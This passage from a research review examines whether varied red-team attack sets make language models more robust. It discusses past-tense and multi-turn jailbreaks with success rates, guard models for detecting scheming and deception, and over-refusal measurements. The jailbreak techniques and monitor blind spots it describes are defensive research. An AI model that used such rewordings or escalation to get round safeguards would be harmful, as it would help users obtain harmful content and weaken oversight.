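$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s\in A} q(s) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{\{s,t\}\subset A} d(s,t)$$

Here q(s) is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the answer's tokens, which helps keep out gibberish. The distance d(s,t) is the angle between the embeddings of two answers. Hajra and colleagues set λ to 64, so distance counts for far more than fluency. Finding the best set exactly would take too long, so the program adds one answer at a time, which guarantees at least half of the best possible score.

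After fine-tuning, they drew 64 plain samples for each request and counted an attack as successful if any was harmful. This is a much harsher test than judging a single answer. If the chance of a harmful answer is ρ, the chance of at least one in N samples is 1 − (1 − ρ)^N. With N = 64, a model that gives a harmful answer 1% of the time fails the test 47% of the time.

| Source of harmful answers | Average cosine distance between them | Attack success rate after tuning |
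|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 75% |
| Plain sampling | 0.31 | 36% |
| Diverse beam search | 0.24 | 41% |
| PDPS | 0.47 | 24% |

The distances in the table are for Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. They show that the method with "diverse" in its name gave less varied harmful answers than plain sampling, which explains why it did worse. Asked for a plan to commit identity theft, the model mostly produced the same list of steps with small changes of wording, because the penalty applies to single tokens and not to the meaning of the whole answer. Raising the penalty didn't help. In a test on Llama-2-7b-chat, it reduced the average number of non-blank answers from about 22 out of 64 to about 11.

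The most varied harmful answers gave the best protection, and the least varied gave the worst. This fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose variety also came from the model's own behaviour rather than from the attack prompts.

But Hajra and colleagues equalised the number of answers each method generated, not the number of harmful ones. Across four models and four benchmarks, PDPS found at least one harmful answer for 96% of requests, plain sampling for 70% and diverse beam search for 61%. The methods rank in the same order on protection, so the amount of usable training data could explain the protection results.

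Either variety or the number of harmful answers could explain diverse beam search's weaker protection, depending on which model and benchmark were used. The untuned success rate of 75% matches the plain-sampling result for two combinations in the main experiments. If the combination was Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, diverse beam search found harmful answers for 88% of requests, more than plain sampling did, so its weaker protection would suggest that variety matters. If it was Llama-2-13b-chat on a benchmark called MaliciousInstruct, diverse beam search found them for only 37%, and the shortage of harmful answers would be enough to explain the result. Rerunning the comparison with, say, 500 harmful answers from each method would be an easy way to settle the question.

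### Adding more kinds of failure

A guard model is a classifier, like the judge. An experiment on guards can show whether varied safety data helps a model recognise kinds of harm it hasn't seen, but not whether a chatbot learns to refuse, because a guard doesn't answer the user.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained guards on about 85,000 labelled conversations that left out seven kinds of failure. The omitted failures include jailbreaks, insecure code, extreme flattery, and scheming, in which the assistant plans in its private reasoning to harm the user without being noticed. The main measure is recall, the share of unsafe conversations a guard flags when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of ordinary safe ones.

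They then added some of the missing kinds to the training data and tested on the others. Better results on those others wouldn't by themselves prove that variety helps, because two kinds of failure may be similar. For example, a guard trained on one form of deception about software tools got better at spotting another.

To allow for this, Feng and colleagues compared two arrangements for each kind of failure. In the first, they trained six guards, each with a different one of the other six kinds added to its training data, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained a single guard on all six kinds together. Both arrangements benefit if some of the six kinds resemble the one being tested, so an advantage for the single guard should come from seeing the varied data together. The table gives recall for guards based on Gemma 2 9B.

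| Kind of failure tested | Original guard | Any of six guards | One guard, six kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

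Training a guard on six kinds of examples together made it much better at detecting scheming and hidden tool use, but helped little with most of the other kinds. Detection of scheming improved on all six models that Feng and colleagues tried, while detection of jailbreaks got worse on five. On two of the models, this guard was about three points worse than the original at spotting attempts to control the user. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't rely on data diversity alone.

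The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard. Each of the six separate guards can raise a false alarm on 1% of safe conversations, so together they might flag as many as 6%, while the single guard has to stay at 1%. It would probably have caught more if its threshold had been set to match their combined rate. But the single guard also trained on roughly 8,000 to 9,700 extra conversations, while each separate guard had at most about 2,200. Because the numbers of examples aren't equal here either, even the improvement on scheming can't confidently be attributed to variety.

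Recall on jailbreaks rose above the original guard's on five of the six models after the other kinds of failure were added, although none of the added data contained jailbreaks. This is weak evidence that varied safety data helps with unfamiliar attacks. However, the near-zero results on insecure code show that training on six kinds of failure may teach a model almost nothing about a seventh.

### The missing experiment

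None of these studies varies the number of effective attacks and their variety separately while holding strength fixed. Doing so would take three attack sets from one attacker model, using clusters of similar prompts as the measure of variety:

- 1,000 effective attacks from 100 clusters, or 10 per cluster.
- 1,000 effective attacks from 10 clusters, or 100 per cluster.
- 100 effective attacks from 10 clusters, or 10 per cluster.

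The two larger sets have the same number of examples, so comparing them shows the effect of variety. Comparing the two sets with 10 clusters, which are equally varied, shows the effect of adding examples. The test attacks should come from generators that supplied no training prompts.

The toy formula from the coverage argument gives a rough idea of what to expect, here with 100 clusters instead of eight regions and a constant of 5 instead of 50, so that each cluster needs fewer examples. For the number view, the assumption is that n effective attacks of any kind leave a share e^(−n/500) of all attacks working. If the method matters most, the three sets should give similar results under any one training method, with a large gap between refusal tuning and LAT. The figures in the last two columns are made up to show that pattern.

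| Attack set | Variety matters | Number matters | Method matters: refusal tuning | Method matters: LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from 100 clusters | 14% | 14% | 35% | 10% |
| 1,000 from 10 clusters | 90% | 14% | 35% | 10% |
| 100 from 10 clusters | 91% | 82% | 40% | 12% |

The views differ most clearly on the second row. A thousand attacks from 10 clusters should protect hardly better than a hundred if protection comes from variety, but as well as a thousand from 100 clusters if it comes from the number of attacks. The real result would probably fall in between, and its position would show how far refusals spread from one cluster to another.

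A fourth set, with 100 attacks from 100 clusters, would be a useful check. If the variety view is right, 82% of attacks would still work after fine-tuning on this set, compared with 90% after fine-tuning on 1,000 attacks from 10 clusters.

With the original constant of 50, 82% of attacks still work after training on the most varied set, compared with 91% after training on the narrower set of 1,000. The difference is small because the most varied set has too few examples of each kind of attack, but someone who saw only this result might conclude that variety hardly matters. Repeating the experiment with 5,000 attacks would distinguish between these explanations.

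Building the sets shouldn't be too hard. A pool with 100 successful prompts in each of 10 clusters and 10 in each of 90 others needs at least 1,900 successes. Kwon and colleagues' attacker found 134 clusters among roughly 950 successes, so a much larger batch from a similar attacker would probably be enough. Researchers could repeat each prompt 64 times, as Gupta and colleagues did, and choose prompts so that the sets have the same spread of success rates. They should also draw the 10 clusters at random several times, in case one draw includes the most useful ones.

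Training time is harder to equalise. With the same number of steps, a model trained on the set of 100 examples sees each one ten times as often as a model trained on a set of 1,000, and may memorise them. With the same number of passes, it gets only a tenth as many steps. Running both versions is sensible because it shows whether the ranking changes.

The experiment would also need many test attacks and several training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared how vulnerable models were to each prompt in a test set. For pairs of models from the same run with different safety data, the correlation was 0.82 on human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench but only 0.39 on WildJailbreak. Changing the safety data can therefore change which prompts succeed, so a small test may favour one attack set by luck. Researchers need about 700 independent test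 attacks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 15% at the 5% significance level. The fairest third-party test in the cross-attack grids, which used prompts from Jailbreak-R1, had about 75 that worked on the untuned model.

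## How far the protection reaches beyond the attacks used in training

Even with perfectly matched attack sets, an experiment's result would still depend on which attacks the researchers test with. A model that refuses every new prompt from the attacker used in training may still comply when somebody rewords the request, spreads it over a conversation, or searches for a weakness that fine-tuning missed. Tests get harder as the attacks differ more from the training data, and researchers have run many more easy tests than hard ones.

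### New attacks from the same generator

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues ran one of the first large tests of this kind (*Rainbow Teaming*, 2024). Their method, which Kwon and colleagues later used as a baseline, fills a grid with prompts, one axis covering ten harm categories and the other ten attack styles, such as role-play and misspelling. At each step, a language model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another. A judge then compares the target model's answers to the new prompt and to the one already in that cell, and keeps the prompt that drew the more harmful answer. After 2,000 steps, the grid holds 100 prompts.

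The team attacked Llama 2-chat 7B to fill 15 grids with a total of 1,500 prompts. They fine-tuned the model on 12 of the grids, pairing the prompts with refusals written by the 70B version, and tested it on the other three. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the 300 test prompts successful, and Llama Guard 95%. Afterwards, the figures were 0.3% and 0.7%, or about one and two prompts.

The held-out attacks came from the same generator as the training attacks, and the test grids had the same 100 cells as the training grids. Every test prompt therefore shared its topic and style with about a dozen training prompts.

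Samvelyan and colleagues then ran the whole search again on the tuned model, and 39% of the final prompts worked. That is much lower than the 92% before tuning, but more than a hundred times the rate on the held-out grids.

The two results are compatible because the held-out grids measure how often old attacks still work, while the new search measures how many cells contain any working attack that the program can find. If each try had a 0.3% chance of success, about 165 independent tries per cell would find a working attack in 39% of cells. The real search should need fewer, since it builds on its best earlier prompts.

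Samvelyan and colleagues expected further rounds of attack and fine-tuning to make the model even safer. *SEAS* (2024) reports three such rounds. The final model was about as safe as GPT-4 but slightly less safe than Llama3-8B-Instruct, which experts had red-teamed with hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Other attack families

The main experiments in the three GFlowNet studies don't test the tuned models on encoded requests, optimised suffixes or conversations that gradually turn harmful. Of the attacks they do test, the short Jailbreak-R1 scenarios in Kwon and colleagues' grid are about the most different from those used in training. Lee and colleagues leave suffixes to future work. Yun and colleagues discuss role-play, suffixes and multi-turn attacks, but only as related research.

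Both teams distinguish red-teaming, which means looking for a model's weaknesses so that developers can fix them, from the related subject of jailbreaking, which means getting round existing safeguards. This division is reasonable for studying attackers, but it leaves a gap in the evidence on defence. People who attack a released model will use whatever works, and many of the strategies that a developer fails to foresee will be jailbreaks.

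Samvelyan and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model against a different attack generator, PAIR, using 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. PAIR's success rate fell from 14% before fine-tuning to 0% after. The researchers present this as evidence of protection against out-of-distribution attacks, but PAIR had little success even before fine-tuning. It found 14 working prompts, which covered 11 of the requests, and JailbreakBench's own classifier counted only one success. PAIR also usually disguises requests as role-play, which was one of the ten attack styles in the training grids.

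Sheshadri and colleagues trained a model to refuse varied plain requests, then tested it with other kinds of attack. The model resisted most optimised strings, but PAIR succeeded slightly more often than before the training. Training on the plain requests in WildJailbreak also gave little protection against the disguised requests in the same dataset. So training on varied plain requests can protect a model well against one family of attacks and hardly at all against another.

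### Requests in the past tense

A simple rewording can get past refusal training. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) turned requests for instructions into questions about how people did something in the past. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite each of 100 JailbreakBench requests up to 20 times, and counted an attack as successful if any version drew a harmful answer. The table shows attack success rates with GPT-4 as the judge.

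| Target model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 45% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

A single past-tense attempt already succeeded on GPT-4o 57% of the time, so the use of 20 attempts doesn't explain the gap. The success rate after 20 attempts also depends on the judge. Switching to Llama-3 70B lowered it from 88% to 65% on GPT-4o and from 53% to 25% on Claude. The two o1 models, which reason before they answer, often gave vaguer information that would have been less useful to an attacker.

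R2D2 is the most relevant model here because its developers had trained it against GCG strings. That training did not obviously help it resist requests reworded in a different tense. GPT-4o had a similar weakness. GCG suffixes written for another model worked on it only 1% of the time, compared with 47% on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI had apparently protected GPT-4o against this technically sophisticated family of attacks while leaving it open to a change of tense, which requires no technical skill.

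The past-tense attack worked almost every time on most models for hacking and fraud, and less often for harassment and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that requests in these last two categories contain more telltale words, which would help a model recognise them in any tense. They also point out that refusal training tends to carry over to other languages, even though translating a request seems to a person like a much bigger change than putting it in the past tense. People therefore can't rely on intuition to judge which attacks a training set covers.

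Fine-tuning easily closed the gap for past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on another 50 requests. When the past-tense examples made up 5% of the data, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 22%.

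A few hundred examples of one rewording protected the model on requests it hadn't seen, though all of its earlier refusal training had failed to cover that rewording. Protection spread easily from one topic to another within the same attack style, but not from one style to another. This fits the coverage argument better if the regions are attack styles than if they are topics.

The amount of harmless data also mattered. With the same 394 examples and about 19,300 ordinary conversations instead of about 7,500, past-tense requests still succeeded 24% of the time. An experiment that compares attack sets therefore needs to keep the amount of harmless data constant.

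Later results suggest that training on other styles of attack can give some protection against past-tense requests. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on requests disguised with ReNeLLM halved the success rate of past-tense requests, though a fifth of them still worked.

Developers can also add each new attack to the training data once it is published. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes using GPT-4o to extract attack strategies from earlier research, including the past-tense attack. This is sensible for defence, but the past-tense attack will gradually stop being a useful held-out test. A new model that refuses past-tense requests may have learned to recognise harmful intent in any wording, or it may have been trained on that attack.

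### Attacks spread over a conversation

Multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and work towards a harmful one, so no single message needs to look dangerous. *X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses cooperating language models to write these attacks. One model plans several approaches, each with its own persona and setting. Another holds the conversation, and a third scores every answer. If the score drops, the system rewrites its last message and tries again.

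XGuard-Train is a set of about 30,000 conversations that X-Teaming generated from 10,000 harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Where an attack had succeeded, the harmful answer was replaced with a refusal. The comparison set, SafeMTData, comes from another attacker, ActorAttack. Its conversations are also roughly five turns long, but its attack plans are less varied, with an average distance between embeddings of 0.28, compared with 0.70 for X-Teaming's plans.

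Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned models on general data alone, on general data plus SafeMTData, and on general data plus 14,000 of the XGuard-Train conversations. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | Safety data | X-Teaming attacks | ActorAttack attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 80.5% | 44.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% |
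| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 79.2% | 21.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% |

Each attacker is least successful against the copy trained on its own conversations. The headline 28.3% improvement in resistance comes from averaging the two columns for Llama, so half of each average comes from testing a copy against the attacker whose conversations it was trained on.

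A fairer comparison tests each training set only against the attack generator that wasn't used to build it. On Llama, XGuard-Train cut ActorAttack's success rate by 57%, and SafeMTData cut X-Teaming's by 39%. On Qwen, the reductions were 15% and 2%. The more varied set, XGuard-Train, produced the larger reduction on both models, but it gave Qwen little protection against a multi-turn attacker left out of its training data. XGuard-Train is also much larger (20 times the size of SafeMTData according to the abstract, ten times according to the ethics statement), so its advantage may come from the number of conversations.

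Training on multi-turn attacks did little to protect against single-message attacks, even though many of the underlying requests must have been similar. With XGuard-Train, the success rate of disguised requests from the WildGuard benchmark fell from 25.8% to 23.7% on Llama and rose from 27.3% to 28.8% on Qwen.

An earlier model shows how misleading one held-out generator can be. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData lowered ActorAttack's success rate from 79.0% to 21.4%. It seemed to help against Crescendo, another multi-turn attacker, even more, with a drop from 60.0% to 12.0%. A developer who stopped there would have concluded that the protection generalised well. But X-Teaming succeeded 91.8% of the time on the tuned model, up from 85.5% on the original. (Rahman and colleagues had chosen their system's settings by attacking this tuned model, which gave it some advantage.)

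### Searching again after fine-tuning

X-Teaming adapts to the model it is attacking, so its results depend on how long it runs. The main text gives the 22.6% success rate for the Llama copy tuned on XGuard-Train, but the results table lists 52.2% for a run with the full configuration of 50 plans and ten turns per request. For the SafeMTData copy, the two figures are 49.1% and 93.7%. Rahman and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, but the larger search is the likely reason. If so, it more than doubled the success rate on the XGuard-Train copy, the better protected of the two, without any other change to the attack.

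Tests on a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on SafeMTData support the same conclusion. The attack succeeded 70.7% of the time with 10 plans per request and no rewriting of failed messages, and 97.6% with 40 plans. The full configuration also worked against commercial models, succeeding on 67.9% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o both planned these attacks and judged the answers, although its judgments matched a separate classifier's about 85% of the time.

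*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) compared old attacks with new searches on four generations of Google's Gemma models. Mitra ran three searches against each generation, then replayed the resulting attacks on the other three. The search method is similar to Rainbow Teaming and fills a grid of 288 cells defined by strategy, encoding and type of harm.

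On Gemma 4, attacks found on earlier generations succeeded 14% to 18% of the time, while attacks from a fresh search succeeded 33.9% of the time. A developer who tested only the old attacks would have underestimated the model's vulnerability by about half. Gemma 3 had a similar gap, where the old attacks succeeded 44% to 46% of the time and those from a fresh search succeeded 68.7% of the time.

Mitra takes the low replay rates as a sign that Gemma 4's improvements reach beyond the attacks that worked on earlier versions. That is plausible, but the study can't show which part of Google's training was responsible. The models also differ in size, from 7 to 31 billion parameters, and the last two can process images.

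Adaptation may not explain the whole gap on Gemma 4. Mitra also sent each model 400 plain HarmBench requests and found that the evolved attacks succeeded only 7 to 14 percentage points more often. The success rate for plain requests on Gemma 4 was therefore roughly 20% to 27%, which is higher than for the replayed attacks, perhaps because Gemma 4 recognises some of the encodings that worked on earlier versions. The comparison is rough because the grid and the plain requests may cover the harm categories in different proportions.

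The judge adds more uncertainty. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored all the answers, and it classified every copyright attack on Gemma 4 as successful. When Mitra checked 52 stored answers with a 70-billion-parameter version, the larger model classified only half of the copyright answers as harmful. On harm in general, the two models agreed only slightly more often than chance. The true rate on Gemma 4 may therefore be well below 33.9%, though the smaller model also scored the replayed attacks.

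The same problem is more extreme in Samvelyan and colleagues' results. Attacks they developed against Mistral 7B worked on that model 96% of the time but on Llama 2-chat 7B only 1% of the time, even with four chances per prompt. A search aimed at Llama 2-chat found attacks that worked on it 95% of the time. Using the Mistral attacks as a benchmark would have made Llama 2-chat look almost perfectly safe before any extra fine-tuning.

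The cross-attack grids have the same weakness, which Yun and colleagues could fix by training a sixth attacker against the finished model. Training the five attackers for their method took about 22.5 hours, so a sixth would add about 4.5. If it found almost no successful attacks, that would be much stronger evidence of robustness than the 99.7% defence rate on prompts collected earlier. For a fair comparison, they would need to search for attacks on the GFlowNet copy for just as long.

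Of the fine-tuned models discussed so far, those trained with Han and colleagues' on-policy method have the best record against an adaptive attacker. But that attacker started from the same style of jailbreak as the training data, and nobody has reported a comparable search starting from ciphers or multi-turn attacks, so it isn't clear how far the protection reaches.

A single search can also be misleading. Mitra's three searches on Gemma 4 were planned to differ only in their random seed, but they found working attacks in 2.8%, 50.0% and 91.7% of the cybercrime cells. If a developer ran one search before fine-tuning and one after, a difference that large could be due to chance.

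### Tests that the model may have seen

Developers may train on a public benchmark's prompts or on close copies of them, so the benchmark can stop being a held-out test without anybody noticing. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) looked for signs of this in ten guard models that screen requests before they reach a chatbot. The test had 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which presented a harmful request as academic research or a corporate project.

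The best guard overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. The public score alone greatly overstates how well the guard handles unfamiliar attacks. Young suggests that the guards' training data contained some of the public prompts.

The 57-point gap is somewhat inflated because the two sets contain different proportions of harmless prompts. By Young's totals, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that let every prompt through would score about 38% on the public set and 7% on the new set, a 31-point gap with no memorisation involved.

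Most of the gap remains after this correction. Even if Qwen3Guard classified every harmless public prompt correctly, it must have caught at least 85% of the harmful public prompts. It can't have caught more than about 36% of the new harmful prompts, so the drop is at least 49 percentage points. The new prompts may simply be harder, since they include borderline cases and subtle social engineering, and the study can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of prior exposure to the public prompts.

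A small gap alone doesn't make a guard model trustworthy. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points, but it sometimes generated harmful content instead of classifying the prompt.

Reused prompts could affect the fine-tuning experiments in a similar way. Lee et al. and Yun et al. both use AdvBench requests to train or prompt some of their attackers, and JailbreakBench borrows some of its requests from AdvBench. If either team tested its tuned models on JailbreakBench, the models might already have been trained on some of the requests, even if the wording was different. The shared requests would be easy to remove before the test, but it is much harder to check what data the target model was trained on before the researchers downloaded it. This is another reason to write new attacks for the final test.

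## Whether varied attack sets make models refuse harmless requests

Attack success rates need to be read alongside over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses, because a model that refused everything would look perfectly safe. A more varied attack set could plausibly raise or lower over-refusal.

### Learning the disguise instead of the intent

An attack set in which every response is a refusal doesn't show the model what it should keep answering. If every attack is a role-play story with a harmful request inside, the rules "refuse harmful requests", "refuse role-play" and "refuse everything" all fit the data perfectly, and recognising role-play is probably easier than working out what the user wants.

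Adding harmless role-play prompts makes the shortcut costly. If the set has m harmful and b harmless prompts in the same disguise, a model that looks only at the disguise does best by refusing with probability

$$p = \frac{m}{m+b}$$

If the training set has no harmless prompts, the harmful share p is 1, and a model can bring its loss to zero by refusing everything. If the set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, p is one half, and a model that can't tell them apart has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69 per prompt, on the choice between refusing and answering. A model that recognises harmful intent can still get close to zero, so training on the equal mix favours it.

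Varied attacks might have a similar effect even if the training set contains no harmless prompts. If the attacks include role-play, ciphers and past-tense questions, a rule like "refuse role-play" doesn't cover them all, and harmful intent is the main thing they have in common. A model trained on them might learn to refuse based on intent, and so refuse fewer harmless requests than one trained on a narrow set.

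The model might instead learn a separate shortcut for each disguise. If ten disguises each appear in a different 2% of harmless requests, a model that refuses one disguise would refuse 2% of harmless requests, and a model that refuses all ten would refuse 20%. If the training data contains only attacks, a rule of refusing everything also fits it, however varied the attacks are. Harmless examples are needed to rule out such broad rules, because varied attacks can only rule out rules that are too narrow.

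### Tests of over-refusal

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues described this problem in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They added safety examples to the ordinary instructions used to fine-tune Meta's early LLaMA model. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the data, made the model much safer. When they added too many, it began refusing harmless requests that only resembled harmful ones, a behavior they called exaggerated safety. The three GFlowNet teams later took some of their warm-up prompts from this project.

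XSTest, by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), measures this behaviour with 250 harmless prompts, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 harmful prompts, because without them a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. OR-Bench, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), has about 80,000 prompts, written by language models, that sound harmful but aren't. About 1,000 of the hardest form a separate test.

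Prompts in these tests are mostly short and undisguised, so a model can do well on them and still refuse a harmless request written as a long role-play. This happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash after Irpan and colleagues trained it with DPO. A developer who trains on disguised attacks also needs to test with disguised harmless requests.

### What the GFlowNet studies checked

Lee et al. and Yun et al. used the same six tests of general ability to check whether fine-tuning had damaged their models. The table shows accuracy on these tests before and after each team fine-tuned its models on its own attack set.

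| Test | Gemma-2b-it before | After | Qwen2.5-1.5B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 40.4% | 39.3% | 75.7% | 76.5% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 56.0% | 55.8% | 37.7% | 39.0% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 47.7% | 48.2% | 24.1% | 27.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 36.1% | 35.8% | 43.2% | 43.6% |
| Winogrande (resolving pronouns) | 53.8% | 54.2% | 52.5% | 51.9% |
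| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 1.4% | 9.9% | 11.5% |

Both teams conclude that the models can still follow instructions, but these tests are poorly suited to detecting over-refusal. Five of them are multiple choice and are usually scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, so the model never gets a chance to refuse. GSM8k requires a written answer, but Gemma solved so few problems to begin with that refusing all of them would have lowered its score by less than one point.

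Qwen's GSM8k score is slightly more reassuring, since a model that refused all arithmetic couldn't have risen from 9.9% to 11.5%. But school mathematics problems don't look like attacks, so a model could refuse every question about poisons, burglary or computer security and still score almost the same on these tests.

Kwon and colleagues tested for over-refusal only with MMLU. Their target model scored 60.4% before fine-tuning and 60.1% or 60.2% after, whichever of four attack sets they used. They take this as evidence that the model isn't simply refusing. But MMLU probably doesn't measure over-refusal, so the similar scores are weak evidence that variety has no effect on it, even though the sets ranged from 18 to 134 unique attacks.

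General tests can detect an extreme case, such as the collapse in gpt-oss-20b's mathematics score after consistency training, but a model that refuses a third of harmless medical questions would probably pass these tests.

### Harmless prompts in the attack sets

The judge scores each prompt together with its answer, so a reasonable question can end up in the attack set just because the target answered it badly. Lee and colleagues list "Create an exciting plan to save and save something from a casino" among their successful attacks. Llama-2-7b-chat's plan included hacking the casino's security system, and Llama Guard scored the exchange 0.81.

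That score is defensible because the answer reads like a plan for a robbery, but the garbled prompt doesn't clearly ask for one. Pairing the prompt with a better answer would fix the problem, whereas pairing it with a refusal teaches the model to turn down a request it could have answered safely.

Some of the attacks that Yun and colleagues list have the same problem. One is the question of whether it is wrong to be prejudiced against people from Brazil. Llama-3.2-3B replied that such prejudice wasn't inherently wrong, which the judge reasonably classified as hate. The right answer was yes, and a model fine-tuned to refuse the question can't give that answer.

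In other cases the problem seems to be the judge. The attacks include a request to research Spain's laws against attacking people and a request for a strategy to keep other users off one's own network. Llama Guard 2 classified both as specialised advice, a category that covers medical, legal and financial advice as well as claims that dangerous things are safe. Many ordinary questions to a chatbot would fall under it. Yun and colleagues chose these samples to illustrate the range of categories, so the samples don't show how common such prompts are in the full set.

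A varied attacker is more likely to find the judge's errors. The REINFORCE attacker repeats one question about breaking into a network, so training on its attacks can teach the model to over-refuse only questions about network access. Each new attacker in Active Attacks has to look for reward elsewhere, and if the judge wrongly flags medical advice as harmful, asking medical questions is a good way to earn it. The attack set then includes prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes as well as prompts that expose the target's real weaknesses, and both increase the measured variety.

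Variety could plausibly raise over-refusal this way, but the capability tests can't measure the size of the effect. Yun and colleagues could measure it by asking their tuned copies ordinary medical and legal questions. They could also reduce it by running a second classifier on each prompt without its answer and leaving out the prompts it labels harmless.

### Training on hard attacks, with and without harmless prompts

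Gupta and colleagues measured over-refusal directly in the experiment comparing the hardest half of an attack pool with a random half. They used a three-judge vote, which reduces the effect of any one judge's errors. For each attack, the safe answer was one that the target model itself had written and the judges had not found harmful, so it wasn't necessarily a flat refusal.

They first fine-tuned each model on about 1,200 attacks alone, then repeated the training with one harmless prompt after every attack. The harmless prompts came from WildJailbreak and had the same role-play and hypothetical framings as the attacks. A control copy trained only on plain harmless prompts. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct (8B) and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (3B). Its plain requests come from WildGuardMix, and the other test prompts are new ones from WildJailbreak.

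| Training prompts | Attacks succeeding, 8B | 3B | Disguised harmless refused, 8B | 3B | Plain harmless refused, 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 20.1% | 22.4% | 14.3% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Plain harmless only | 12.8% | 11.8% | 32.4% | 17.6% | 4.7% | 4.1% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 1.1% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 32.0% | 55.1% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 0.9% | 78.6% | 91.4% | 35.7% | 43.5% |
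| Hardest half + harmless | 5.1% | 3.4% | 49.0% | 66.2% | 14.3% | 19.0% |
| Random half + harmless | 7.9% | 6.8% | 30.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% | 13.7% |

Training on attacks alone cut attack success to between 1% and 3%, but the models then refused most harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. On two sets of these requests, from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix, refusal rates rose from 14–22% to 74–94%. The models also refused a third to a half of plain harmless requests, so they had learned to refuse more than role-play.

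The control copies show that the attacks caused most of this. Training on plain harmless prompts raised refusals of disguised harmless prompts by at most 10 points, while training on attacks raised them by around 60 points or more.

Adding harmless prompts reduced refusals of disguised requests to 30–51% on the 8B model and 52–72% on the 3B model, but attack success also rose by 2 to 6 percentage points. Even the best copies refused more harmless requests than the untuned models.

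How Gupta and colleagues chose the harmless prompts may explain some of the remaining refusals. They sampled four answers to each prompt and dropped any prompt that the model refused all four times, because they had no helpful answer to train on. The 8B model refused 17.5% of the time overall, and it refused about 9% of prompts all four times. If refusals were spread evenly across prompts, that would happen to about one prompt in a thousand, so the model evidently refused some prompts almost every time. The dropped prompts accounted for about half of all its refusals, and the fine-tuning data included no answers to them, although another model could have written some.

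Gupta and colleagues argue that the harmless prompts have to look like jailbreaks, because plain ones don't resemble the requests that models wrongly refuse. They didn't test a mixture of attacks and plain harmless prompts, but the WildJailbreak experiment supports their argument. The general examples in its training data weren't enough to prevent over-refusal of disguised harmless requests.

### Comparing two copies at equal over-refusal

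With harmless prompts included, the 8B copy tuned on the hardest half has an attack success rate 2.8 points lower than the copy tuned on a random half, but part of that difference may arise because it also refuses more harmless requests.

One way to allow for this is to make the random-half copy refuse more, without making it any better at telling requests apart. Suppose a program in front of it rejects a random share r of all requests. If the copy originally allowed a share a of attacks and answered a share u of harmless requests, it now has

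$$a' = (1-r)\,a, \qquad u' = (1-r)\,u$$

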